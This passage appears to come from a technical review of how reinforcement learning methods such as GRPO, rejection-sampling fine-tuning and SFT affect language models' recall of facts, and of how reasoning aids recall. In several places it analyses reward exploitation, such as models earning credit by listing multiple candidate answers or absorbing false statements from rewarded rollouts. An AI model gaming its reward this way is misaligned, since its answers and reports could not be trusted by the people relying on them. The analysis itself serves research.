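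*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning gives a model new reasoning abilities. If it does, the trained model should solve problems that the original model can't solve even with many attempts. The paper found that the original model already produced correct solutions within 128 or 1,024 samples.

The argument is weaker for short factual answers because they are easier to get right by luck. A program is unlikely to pass all its tests by accident. But suppose a model knows only that an event happened within a certain 50-year period and guesses each year equally often. Then 256 samples will include the right year more than 99% of the time. Pass@256 would count this fact as one the model can reach, both before and after training.

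Pass@k can also miss facts that a model holds. The *Inside-Out* experiments by Gekhman and colleagues found right answers that the probe ranked first but the model never produced in 1,000 samples. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning first lets models produce right answers that are otherwise practically unreachable. Calderon and colleagues report that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly.

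The curves should therefore meet if training only improves access, but their meeting doesn't prove that it does. Better guessing could also make them meet, because it too would raise the probability of right answers that started out unlikely.

### Training on the hardest questions

Yang and colleagues used all three models to test, on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, whether a model learns most from questions it sometimes answers correctly. One might expect this because a model has little to improve on questions it always gets right and receives no reward on questions it never gets right.

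They sorted the training questions by the number of correct answers in 128 samples from the untrained model, and trained a separate copy of the model on each group. They left out questions with one or two correct samples, which they considered too hard to tell from noise, and cut the three remaining groups to the same size. They then calculated how much of the gain from the full training set each copy achieved:

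(accuracy with the group − starting accuracy) / (accuracy with all the data − starting accuracy)

| Training questions | Correct answers in 128 samples | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccessible | 0 | 83% |
| Partly accessible | 3–64 | 70% |
| Highly accessible | 65 or more | 31% |
| Inaccessible and partly accessible | 0 or 3–64 | 100% |

The inaccessible questions made up about 18% of the training data but were the most useful group. The 100% for the combination isn't directly comparable with the rows above it, because Yang and colleagues matched the sizes of the combined sets separately.

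The first three shares add up to 184%, so they must overlap. Models trained on quite different questions must have learned much the same thing. This is more consistent with a general improvement in answering questions than with learning particular facts.

#### How a model learns from answers it almost never gives

A right answer can be absent from 128 samples and still turn up in training. Suppose each sample has a 1/128 chance of producing it. All 128 samples will miss it with probability (127/128)¹²⁸, or about 37%, so many such questions end up in the inaccessible group. GRPO draws five rollouts in each of eight passes, and the chance that the answer appears at least once in those 40 rollouts is 1 − (127/128)⁴⁰, or about 27%.

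This assumes the probability stays constant. If training on other questions raises it to 5% for the last four passes, the chance of at least one appearance becomes 69%. The average reward on these questions did start near zero and rise steadily in all three models.

This still doesn't explain why the inaccessible questions taught the models more than the easy ones. Part of the reason may be that the learning signal from a hard question grows as the model improves, while the signal from an easy one shrinks. GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. With groups of five, a question the model gets right 1% of the time produces a mixed group about 5% of the time, and so does a question it gets right 99% of the time. As the model improves, its accuracy on the hard question moves towards 50%, where 94% of groups are mixed, and its accuracy on the easy question moves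 towards 100%, where none are.

The model may also learn different things from the two kinds of question. On an easy question, the right answer is already the model's most likely one, so the model only has to give it more consistently. On a hard question, the model earns a reward only by giving an answer other than its most likely one, which is also what it needs to do on the test questions it gets wrong.

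The judge may also have repeatedly rejected correct answers to some of the inaccessible questions because of their wording. Training on those questions would then teach the model acceptable wording, which would help on every test question. This is probably a small part of the explanation, since clearer phrasing accounts for only about a fifth of the gain by the earlier estimate.

The experiment also lacks a random sample of questions the same size as the three groups, so it is unclear how much of the 83% is due to the difficulty of the questions and how much to GRPO needing little data. The differences between the groups do show that difficulty matters.

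Results on reasoning tasks conflict. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025), training with GRPO on the hardest questions gave the largest gains, 14 to 33 points for three models. But *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that medium-difficulty questions worked best for mathematics, and that training only on the hardest group lowered average scores by 1 to 11 points. The paper suggests that hard problems are useful if the model occasionally solves them, while those it never solves give a weak or misleading signal. A model is probably more likely to guess a one-word answer than a full solution, so fewer factual questions may stay unsolved throughout training.

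### When training fails

GRPO did not help on SimpleQA. Llama went from 5.4% to 4.7%, OLMo from 3.6% to 4.3% and Qwen from 4.2% to 3.9%. These changes are all small enough to be due to chance. SFT, RFT and DPO did not help either. Yang and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards and advise using datasets on which the model already has some success.

Sparse rewards can't be the whole explanation, because the inaccessible questions in the other benchmarks had even fewer successes at the start and still worked well for training. SimpleQA also had only 2,000 training questions, so its models trained on a fifth as many rollouts as those trained on Natural Questions. More importantly, models trained on the other benchmarks, where rewards were plentiful, also improved little on SimpleQA, probably because they don't hold most of the facts it tests.

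For reasoning tasks, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method for dealing with groups in which every rollout fails. A teacher gives guidance on a small number of problems at the edge of the model's ability, so that some rollouts succeed and the model can learn from them through reinforcement learning. The method improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did. It may not carry over to factual questions, since a hint strong enough to get the model to produce the right name might reveal the name itself.

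The scorer can also cause failure. Yang and colleagues repeated the training on Natural Questions using exact match instead of the LLM judge as the reward.

| Accuracy on Natural Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.2% | 22.8% | 21.4% |
| Exact-match reward | 32.1% | 24.2% | 25.1% |
| LLM-judge reward | 46.4% | 36.9% | 34.1% |

Using exact match as the reward achieved only 10–29% of the gain from using the judge. Yang and colleagues again attribute this to sparse rewards. But at the start of training, exact match almost certainly rewarded more rollouts than the judge did on the inaccessible questions, and training on those questions still recovered most of the gain.

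Wrong labels may therefore matter more than sparse ones. If one rollout's answer is "Oasis" and another's is "the band Oasis", exact match marks the first correct and the second wrong, so the model gets contradictory feedback about the same fact. GRPO then lowers the probability of the second answer, although it is correct.

The damage isn't always this large. *MMSearch-R1* (2025), which trained models to search before answering, compared rewards from exact match and from GPT-4o. Average accuracy was 59.5% with the GPT-4o reward, 3.8 points higher than with exact match.

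### Does the model learn anything new?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model facts about its training questions without showing it a reference answer, because the reward identifies which guesses were right. A model that guesses among 50 equally likely years has a 55% chance of naming the right one at least once in 40 rollouts, and training then reinforces that year. The rising reward on inaccessible questions is therefore weak evidence that the model had already stored those facts.

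The test questions are better evidence, because their facts were not in the training data. But a model can also score higher on them by guessing better. It might learn which kinds of answer earn rewards when the subject is unfamiliar, much as the models of Kang and colleagues learned a "blind guess" from unfamiliar examples. The filter for repeated facts doesn't prevent this, since training and test questions can still share answers. The gains on other benchmarks don't rule it out either, because some guessing habits could carry over. Questions whose answers are hard to guess, such as those in *Inside-Out*, would be a better test.

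Other experiments give more direct evidence that training can improve access to facts outside the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on facts a model had probably never seen helped it recall other, common facts.

Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, moved the effect of reinforcement learning from one model to another. They fine-tuned a model on some documents, trained it further with reinforcement learning, and recorded how the second stage changed its parameters. They then added this change to a model that had learned different documents through SFT alone. On closed-book questions about new Wikipedia passages, the resulting model scored 56.9%, compared with 47.0% for SEAL, the strongest earlier method they tested. The reinforcement learning didn't use those passages, so it can't have supplied the facts, though it may have improved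 the form of the answers.

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) shows how practice on some facts can make others easier to retrieve. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to teach a small model made-up capitals. One copy of the model first saw 1,000 facts only as statements ("The capital of A is B"), while another saw the same facts in five forms, including questions. Both then learned 1,000 new facts as statements only. When asked for the new capitals in a list format that neither had seen, the copy trained only on statements got 0% right and the other got 97.7%.

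The early practice helped even when its content was useless. Accuracy in the list format was 90% when the practice facts were about currencies, and 64% when every practice answer was wrong. But the benefit of practice can't be the main reason for GRPO's gain on Natural Questions, because SFT also gave Llama practice with the same questions and did not improve its accuracy.

There is also evidence that reinforcement learning adds new content, including false content. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six models with GRPO and let them reason before answering. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a rollout with false statements in its reasoning could still be rewarded. Atmakuru and Goyal extracted such statements and later tested the models on them with multiple-choice questions.

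After training on rewarded rollouts that contained false statements, the models chose those statements 4.8 percentage points more often. For false statements about questions outside the training set, the rise was only 0.2 points. The effect was just as strong when the model had corrected itself later in the same rollout, and it persisted through another pass over the data. A KL penalty with the same weight that Yang and colleagues used reduced the effect by only about half a point.

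Yang and colleagues' models answered without reasoning, so their rollouts could not include side claims of this kind. In models that reason, Atmakuru and Goyal found the strongest memorization on questions with the fewest correct rollouts, probably because GRPO gives a rare correct rollout a larger advantage. These questions are similar to the ones Yang and colleagues recommend prioritizing.

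## Six training objectives on facts the model could not retrieve

Yang and colleagues' comparison left it unclear whether GRPO needs wrong answers as well as fresh samples. Zhang and colleagues separated the two factors more cleanly in a smaller experiment. They trained a model on facts it had probably never seen, separately with each of six objectives, and tested it on common facts it had failed to produce.

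The idea came from comparing publicly released models. On a multiple-choice test about medical codes, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 77.8% and its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, scored 54.1%. Prompting V3 to recall the code's place in the classification before answering raised its score to 71.7%, so V3 seems to have already had much of the knowledge. But released models differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show what reinforcement learning contributed.

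### Rare facts for training, common facts for testing

Zhang and colleagues took 5,000 PopQA questions and counted how often each subject appeared within 100 tokens of its answer in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. They treated facts with a count of zero as unseen and those with a count above 100 as common. They then asked Qwen3-8B each of these questions three times and kept only those it got wrong every time.

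This left 731 rare facts for training and 208 common facts for testing, after they made sure no relation appeared in both sets. The training questions ask for the director, screenwriter, producer, author or genre of a work. Of the test questions, 100 ask for a composer, 37 are about capitals, 35 ask for someone's father or mother, 11 ask for a birthplace, and 25 ask for an occupation, religion, sport or country.

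Any rise in accuracy on the test questions can't come from answers in the training data. The labels "unseen" and "common" are approximate because Qwen3's own training data isn't public and may differ from Dolma.

A model can earn some reward on facts it has never seen because GRPO drew 16 rollouts per question in each of three passes, which gives 48 tries, and some of the answers are easy to guess. For example, 161 of the training questions ask for a genre, and a model that keeps answering "drama" will sometimes be right. The model may also have seen some of the facts classed as unseen.

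### The six arms and their results

All six arms used the same questions and settings, including LoRA and about 140 updates. SFT trained on one acceptable answer from the dataset, chosen at random. The two RFT arms differed only in how often they drew new rollouts, and so did the three GRPO arms.

| Arm | When it sampled answers | Correct out of 208 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Never | 2 | 0.96% |
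| Static RFT | Once, from the starting model | 5 | 2.40% |
| Iterated RFT | For every batch | 20 | 9.62% |
| Offline GRPO | Once, from the starting model | 7 | 3.37% |
| Epoch-refresh GRPO | Once per pass over the data | 16 | 7.69% |
| Online GRPO | Before every update | 21 | 10.1% |

For the main comparisons, Zhang and colleagues calculated 95% intervals by repeatedly resampling the test questions.

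| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Static RFT over SFT | +1.44 | −0.96 to 3.85 |
| Iterated RFT over static RFT | +7.21 | 3.37 to 11.54 |
| Epoch-refresh GRPO over offline GRPO | +4.33 | 0.48 to 8.65 |
| Online GRPO over epoch-refresh GRPO | +2.40 | −2.40 to 7.21 |
| Online GRPO over offline GRPO | +6.73 | 2.88 to 11.06 |
| Online GRPO over iterated RFT | +0.48 | −3.85 to 4.81 |

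Fresh samples clearly helped, both with and without contrast. Training on the model's own answers instead of the dataset's made little difference when the model generated them only once. Contrast added two correct answers with stale samples (offline GRPO compared with static RFT) and one with fresh samples (online GRPO compared with iterated RFT).

However, online GRPO and iterated RFT recovered only some of the same facts. The width of the last interval implies that the two models had about 10 correct answers in common, and that each got about 10 that the other missed. Two runs of the same method might differ just as much, but there is no way to check because each arm ran with a single random seed. The intervals are also too narrow because they leave out this variation between runs.

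Zhang and colleagues repeated two of the six objectives on the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, where online GRPO reached 7.05% and SFT 0.64%. They didn't test the other four on that model, so the finding about contrast comes from one model.

### How far to trust the test

Because the test contains only questions the model had failed, the model's score starts at zero and can't fall. Even random changes to its answers could raise the score a little. The SFT and static RFT arms are a partial check on this, since they also changed the model and gained almost nothing. But the test doesn't measure whether online GRPO made the model forget facts it used to get right.

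The size of the gain is at least plausible. Yang and colleagues found that GRPO corrected 6–13% of the Natural Questions errors for which the right answer had never appeared in 128 samples, and online GRPO's 10.1% is within that range.

Nearly half of the test questions ask for a composer. The training data did not include this relation, but it did include directors, screenwriters and producers, who are also people credited on a work. The 25 questions about occupations, religions, sports and countries are easier to guess than the rest. A breakdown by relation would show whether the 21 correct answers include hard ones, such as the names of people's fathers.

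The reward is a bigger concern because a rollout earned full marks if it contained any acceptable answer, and responses could be up to 10,000 tokens long. On the Boardwalk question, a response that named both The Stone Roses and Oasis would count as correct. A model can therefore raise its reward by mentioning more candidates without getting better at choosing between them.

If the same check also scored the test answers, this could explain part of the gain in every arm that trained on the model's own responses. SFT couldn't learn the trick, because it trained on a single answer per question. Iterated RFT and online GRPO could both learn it, which would make their scores more alike. Counting the names in each response would show whether they did.

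The length limit also left the model room to reason before answering, which Yang and colleagues' prompt did not allow. Some of the gains here could come from the model writing down related facts first.

Zhang and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the highest reward in short reinforcement learning runs and used it for every arm. SFT and static RFT might have done better with a different rate.

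### Disagreement over contrast

Zhang and colleagues conclude that repeated sampling from the current model produces most of the gain and that contrast adds little. Yang and colleagues credit the combination of the two, because their iterated RFT fell far short of GRPO.

Chance in the choice of test questions doesn't easily explain the conflict. With Llama on Natural Questions, RFT missed 60% of GRPO's gain. If it had missed the same proportion here, online GRPO would have led iterated RFT by about 6 points, which is above the interval's upper end of 4.81. But even a lead of 4.81 points would be nearly half of online GRPO's gain. The experiment is therefore evidence against contrast as the main cause, but contrast could still have a modest or even fairly large benefit.

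One theoretical reason to expect the near-tie is that contrast does not change the direction of the average update when the samples are fresh. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) also proves that fine-tuning only on valid samples moves a model in the same direction as REINFORCE with 0/1 rewards.

Similar evidence comes from mathematics. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, trained models to solve problems with less reasoning. Their method fine-tunes the current model only on its own solutions that are both correct and short. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 59.9% accuracy on five benchmarks. The most accurate reinforcement learning method they tested averaged 59.8% and used more than twice as many tokens. Zhao and colleagues attribute their method's success mainly to on-policy data.

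Neither group tested online DPO, and Zhang and colleagues did not test DPO at all. Their offline GRPO arm is the closest match to Yang and colleagues' offline DPO. Both methods contrast right and wrong answers in a fixed dataset, and both gained little.

### A counting task with three refreshes

The two experiments used different versions of iterated RFT. Zhang and colleagues drew new samples for every batch, while Yang and colleagues drew them once per pass over 10,000 questions. If positive-only training needs very recent samples, both results could be right.

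*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) provides some evidence on this from a task that doesn't involve facts. In each problem, the model has to carry out a series of steps on a range of whole numbers. In one, it has to take the numbers from 7 to 32, keep the multiples of 7, apply three more operations and give the most frequent result.

Chaudhry registered the hypotheses and the criterion for success before training. For the main comparison, Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 73 problems that the model had solved in one to seven of eight attempts, with three seeds per arm. Static RFT used the best of nine combinations of learning rate and training length, while GRPO used a published recipe with no tuning.

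| Training | Rounds of sampling | Accuracy on 300 test problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 67.3% |
| Static RFT | 1 | 66.9% |
| Iterated RFT | 3 | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 300 | 77.8% |

GRPO beat static RFT by 10.9 points (interval 6.7 to 15.1). Iterated RFT closed 3.2 points of this gap (0.2 to 6.2), or about 30%, but GRPO still led it by 7.7 points (3.7 to 11.7).

GRPO's lead over static RFT is reliable. GRPO had more rollouts in this comparison, but it also led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other sets of problems where both methods had the same number of rollouts. The true lead may be larger, because GRPO's longer responses more often hit the length limit and scored zero.

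The evidence for iterated RFT is weaker. Chaudhry added that arm after seeing the test results, so it isn't part of the preregistered comparison. Its gain is also not much larger than 2.3 points, which is how much accuracy could change when the same model ran on a different machine.

GRPO also refreshed its samples 100 times as often, had a higher learning rate and used more rollouts, so the remaining 7.7 points can't be attributed to contrast alone. Chaudhry didn't test RFT with new samples at every step and says the results therefore don't contradict studies in which such methods matched GRPO.

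The mix of problems may also be a cause. RFT kept every correct sample, so easy problems dominated its data. In a larger set with equal shares of easy, medium and hard problems, only 595 of the 7,961 samples it kept came from hard ones. GRPO stops learning from a problem once all eight rollouts are correct, so more of its training goes to the others. Most of GRPO's gain came from the hardest third of the test, where its accuracy rose from 29.0% to 52.7%. Static RFT stayed at or below about 30% on that third, whichever problems it trained on.

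### Does the refresh rate explain the conflict?

The table shows RFT's gain over the untrained model as a share of GRPO's gain for each of four experiments. RAFT is the positive-only method that Xiong and colleagues tested on mathematics.

| Experiment | When RFT drew new samples | Share of GRPO's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, common facts | Every batch | 95% |
| Xiong and colleagues, mathematics (RAFT) | Every 1,024 problems | 84–88% |
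| Yang and colleagues, Natural Questions | Every pass over 10,000 questions | 18–44% |
| Chaudhry, counting | Three rounds in total | 27% |
| Zhang and colleagues, common facts | Never after the start | 24% |
| Chaudhry, counting | Never after the start | None |

RFT comes closer to GRPO when its samples are fresher, as the refresh-rate explanation predicts. But the experiments differ in tasks, models and many other details, so this pattern is only suggestive. Comparisons within a single experiment are more reliable, and they show a large benefit from refreshing the samples only in the work of Zhang and colleagues.

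Fresh samples could help RFT by giving the model another chance at questions on which every earlier sample was wrong. They could also keep it from training repeatedly on the same few answers, which may teach it those facts without improving its recall of others.

There is also evidence against the explanation. When Zhang and colleagues refreshed GRPO's samples once per pass, about every 46 updates, GRPO kept 76% of the online version's gain. If RFT had also kept 76% of its gain, it would have reached about 7% on their test, but it would have had to fall to about 4% to match Yang and colleagues' result with Llama. The explanation therefore requires positive-only training to be considerably more sensitive to stale samples than GRPO is. Zhang and colleagues did not run RFT with one refresh per pass, which would have tested this directly.

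A positive-only method can get much of the benefit of fresh data by refreshing its samples once per pass. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) studied how much models forget about other tasks when they learn a new one. Training on correct samples from the starting model caused severe forgetting. Drawing new samples from the current model at the start of each pass mostly prevented it, and accuracy on the new task matched or exceeded that of SFT. These results are only weak evidence about recall of new facts.

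In theory, older samples can even speed up learning. In *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed a model that chooses among K answers and trains on its own samples, weighted by their rewards. They prove that the model converges on the best answer however rarely it refreshes its samples, as long as it keeps refreshing them.

The refresh rate matters most when the best answer starts with a small probability x. With K possible answers and new samples at every step, the model can take at least on the order of 1/xᴷ⁻¹ steps to find the best one, because it first reinforces mediocre answers that are already common. With new samples only about every 1/x steps, it needs on the order of (1/x) · log(1/x) steps. For five answers and x = 0.1, that is about 23 steps instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

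The proof shows that fresher samples aren't always better, but it assumes that every answer gets some reward. A factual scorer gives wrong answers no reward, so this trap may not arise for facts. The proof also considers only one question, so it doesn't cover how training on one fact affects the recall of another.

### Other differences between the experiments

The benchmark explains part of the conflict. Zhang and colleagues used PopQA, and RFT also did fairly well on PopQA for Yang and colleagues, achieving 53–79% of GRPO's gain across their three models. It did this with one refresh per pass, so a slow refresh rate doesn't always limit RFT. However, their training and test questions shared templates, which may have helped every method.

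The difficulty of the training questions could also matter. Zhang and colleagues trained only on questions that the model had failed three times, and wrong answers to such hard questions contribute little to GRPO's average update. The two methods differ more on Natural Questions, which includes many questions that the model sometimes gets right.

The benefit of contrast may also take time to appear. Zhang and colleagues' runs lasted about 140 updates, compared with about 625 for Yang and colleagues' GRPO. In Xiong and colleagues' mathematics experiments, GRPO pulled ahead of positive-only training only later, as the outputs of positive-only training became less varied.

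*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) supports this account. Training only on tokens with zero or positive advantages reduced entropy more than any other method it compared, while training only on tokens with zero or negative advantages kept entropy high. Wrong answers might therefore help in a long run by keeping the model's samples varied, even if they don't improve the average update. A short run may end before the samples lose their variety.

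Lastly, Yang and colleagues' RFT kept only one correct answer per question, while Zhang and colleagues' kept them all.

The refresh rate plausibly explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it. A direct test would be to train iterated RFT on Natural Questions for as many updates as GRPO, drawing new samples for every batch and keeping every correct answer. If the gap closed, Yang and colleagues' result would reflect their version of RFT more than the role of contrast. If most of the gap remained, contrast would matter on that benchmark after all.

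### Distilled models

Distillation is a form of SFT that trains a model on responses, including reasoning, written by a stronger model, so the data is off-policy. Zhang and colleagues argue that it teaches a model to sound as if it is searching its memory without teaching it to search. They compared four publicly released versions of Qwen2.5-32B: a base model with only pre-training, an instruction-following model, a reasoning model, and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's responses.

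| Accuracy when asked for only the answer | Medical codes | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.1% | 28.1% |
| Instruction-following | 37.9% | 30.2% |
| Distilled | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| Reasoning | 48.2% | 38.6% |

The distilled model did worse than the reasoning model on both tests. It did no better than the instruction-following model on medical codes but scored 3 points higher on PopQA, so distillation can improve recall in some cases.

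Zhang and colleagues also read 40 of the distilled model's wrong responses about medical codes. In 80% of them, the model wrote phrases such as "wait" but never really gave up its first guess. In the rest, it moved between several answers and settled on a wrong one. They didn't report how often these patterns appear in its correct responses or in the reasoning model's errors, so it isn't clear that the patterns caused the mistakes.

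The four versions also went through different training, much of it undisclosed. A fairer test would train the same model on the same questions, once with a stronger model's reasoning and once with its own.

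## Training the reasoning that comes before the answer

Training a model's reasoning is only useful for factual questions if reasoning helps the model recall facts, and it isn't obvious why it should. A mathematics problem usually contains what the model needs to derive the answer, but a model can't deduce the name Oasis from a mention of the Boardwalk.

Reasoning often helps models answer factual questions. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on or off. They sampled 100 answers per question in each mode, using SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 hard-to-guess questions from EntityQuestions. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and the advantage often grew with k. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of k.

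The benefit of reasoning doesn't seem to come from breaking complex questions into steps. About 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions are single-step, and reasoning didn't help noticeably more on the complex ones, though there were too few to compare precisely.

Reasoning also helps mainly with facts the model has encoded. Calderon and colleagues found a recovery rate of 40–65% for encoded facts, compared with 5–20% for facts the models hadn't encoded. Among encoded facts, reasoning improved Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 points for popular ones.

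### Extra computation

A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens before the answer gives it more computation, regardless of their content. Gekhman and colleagues tested whether this extra computation alone helps by replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original, and having the model answer again.

With filler, accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. With its own reasoning, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly smaller subsets of the questions. Filler therefore produced most of the gain in single-answer accuracy, although real reasoning did better across the full range of k.

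The filler might help partly because the model is more used to answering with reasoning switched on. The researchers checked this by including the sentence only once, which worked less well than the full-length filler. On SimpleQA Verified, performance improved with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

### Related facts

The content of the reasoning matters too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that Gemini-2.5-Flash mentioned while reasoning and removed any that repeated the question or stated its answer. They gave the model the remaining facts, either as extra context with reasoning turned off or in place of its reasoning. Both methods worked better than filler text of the same length. On EntityQuestions, a short list of facts in place of the reasoning worked as well as the full reasoning.

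In one question, the model had to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it answered "Jitari Malla". When given a list of the first nine kings that it had recalled itself, it correctly named Birendra. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

The lists could still mention the right answer as one candidate among several. When the researchers removed every fact that mentioned it, the lists helped less, but still clearly more than the filler. This is good evidence that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall, an effect they call factual priming.

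False facts in the reasoning lower accuracy. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

They also estimated that using only reasoning whose facts were all correct would raise the model's accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. Checking the facts required web search, so this isn't a closed-book method, but the estimate suggests that training could reward correct facts in the reasoning as well as correct answers. There are many errors to correct, since 27–46% of the reasoning sentences on TriviaQA contained a false fact in the six models that Atmakuru and Goyal trained.

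### When reasoning does not help

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) proves that extra computation, including reasoning, can't add information about the answer beyond what the trained model already contains. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA from 20.1% to 41.4%, but Qwen3-8B's went from 3.8% to 3.3%, perhaps because the smaller model lacks most of the facts. Once reasoning was on, making it longer didn't consistently improve accuracy for most of the 14 models tested.

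Reasoning can also turn a model's right answer into a wrong one. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that when Qwen3-8B reasoned, its TriviaQA answers went from wrong to right on 11.7% of questions and from right to wrong on 7.5%, a net gain of only about 4 points.

Their remedy, MARGO, puts rollouts with and without reasoning in the same GRPO group. Suppose one of four reasoned answers to a question is correct, and all four direct answers are correct. With rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and before dividing by the standard deviation, the correct reasoned answer would have an advantage of 0.75 in a group of only reasoned answers. In the mixed group, its advantage is 0.375, and the advantage of each wrong answer falls from −0.25 to −0.625. The model therefore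 learns to avoid reasoning that does worse than answering directly. MARGO improved factual accuracy over the methods they compared it with.

### Rewarding the final answer

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning about facts. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Reasoning raised its accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.2% to 60.1%. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised accuracy further, to 61.2%, but didn't help on mathematics problems. Ma and Hewitt took this as a sign that the model wasn't reasoning about facts as well as it could.

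They trained it on TriviaQA with a reward that depended only on the final answer:

reward = a + 0.1 · (f − 1)

Here a is 1 if the answer exactly matches a reference answer, 0.5 if it contains one along with other text, and 0 otherwise. The value of f is 1 if the model puts its answer between the required tags and 0 if not, so a badly formatted response loses 0.1. On the Boardwalk question, "Oasis" would earn 1, "the band Oasis" 0.5 and "The Stone Roses" 0.

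The half credit also applies to an answer that lists several bands including Oasis. If the model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right and a long list has a 60% chance of containing the right answer, the guess earns 0.2 on average and the list 0.3. The reward can therefore favour listing candidates when the model is very unsure.

Each update used 32 questions with eight new rollouts per question. Unlike standard GRPO, the method didn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.01, and training used LoRA. Ma and Hewitt evaluated the model after 1,240 updates, or about 317,000 rollouts.

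They compared this with two baselines:

- **SFT on answers alone** trained the model on TriviaQA's reference answers, with a stock phrase such as "Need answer: Oasis" in place of the reasoning.
- **Static RFT**, which they call Reasoning-SFT, trained the model on 40,000 of its own correct responses, including the reasoning.

### Accuracy under two measures

Ma and Hewitt scored the answers by exact match and by whether they contained a reference answer. For the second measure, GPT-5-mini first extracted the single answer that the response stated most confidently, and only that answer was checked. This prevents a model from scoring well by listing many candidates.

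| Benchmark and measure | Before training | Static RFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, exact match | 36.5% | 38.8% | 63.6% |
| TriviaQA, extracted answer | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 6.0% | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Natural Questions, extracted answer | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA, exact match | 7.5% | 7.3% | 17.0% |
| HotpotQA, extracted answer | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
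| SimpleQA, exact match | 1.8% | 1.9% | 3.3% |
| SimpleQA, extracted answer | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| StrategyQA, exact match | 71.5% | 72.5% | 74.5% |

HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and StrategyQA tests reasoning steps that the question doesn't state. All the gains from reinforcement learning were statistically significant except the one on SimpleQA with extracted answers.

Exact match on TriviaQA rose by 27.1 points, but accuracy on extracted answers rose by only 9.9. The other 17.2 points, nearly two thirds of the exact-match gain, reflect a change in format. Before training, many responses contained a reference answer plus other words, so they failed exact match but counted as correct under the other measure. Format accounts for a similar or larger share of the gain on Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

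The reward encouraged this change directly. If half the answers in a group exactly match the reference and the other half add a few words, the first half get an advantage of +0.25 and the second half −0.25. The model therefore learns to match the reference's wording even on questions it always answers correctly. Static RFT, whose exact-match score barely changed, had no such incentive because its filter accepted any answer that contained a reference.

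Extracted answers give a fairer comparison, but wording can still affect the score. A correct answer counts as wrong if it is phrased differently from all the references, so some of the 9.9-point gain could come from the model learning the names TriviaQA accepts. Yang and colleagues also removed test questions whose facts appeared in training, which Ma and Hewitt don't mention doing. The smaller gains on the other benchmarks are better evidence of a general improvement.

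SFT on answers alone did far worse. In three runs with different settings, exact match was 21–22%, and 25–26% of responses contained a reference answer. The untrained model had scored 45.2% even without reasoning, so losing the reasoning can't explain the whole drop.

Training on unknown facts can damage recall, but two of the three runs made only one pass over the data, which usually does little damage. The learning rate or the artificial reasoning text may also have contributed. This baseline is weak evidence about SFT in general, especially since SFT left Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions almost unchanged in Yang and colleagues' comparison.

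### Did the reasoning improve?

The model's reasoning on TriviaQA grew slightly longer after reinforcement learning, from 94 to 107 tokens on average, but Ma and Hewitt couldn't see a consistent improvement in its quality. When the trained model was right and the original was wrong, the trained model had often just named the answer sooner.

For example, when asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model named Rabindranath Tagore and then settled on "Abdul Hamid". The trained model's entire reasoning was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." When asked where a dam was located, the trained model listed Mexico, Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before correctly choosing Mexico.

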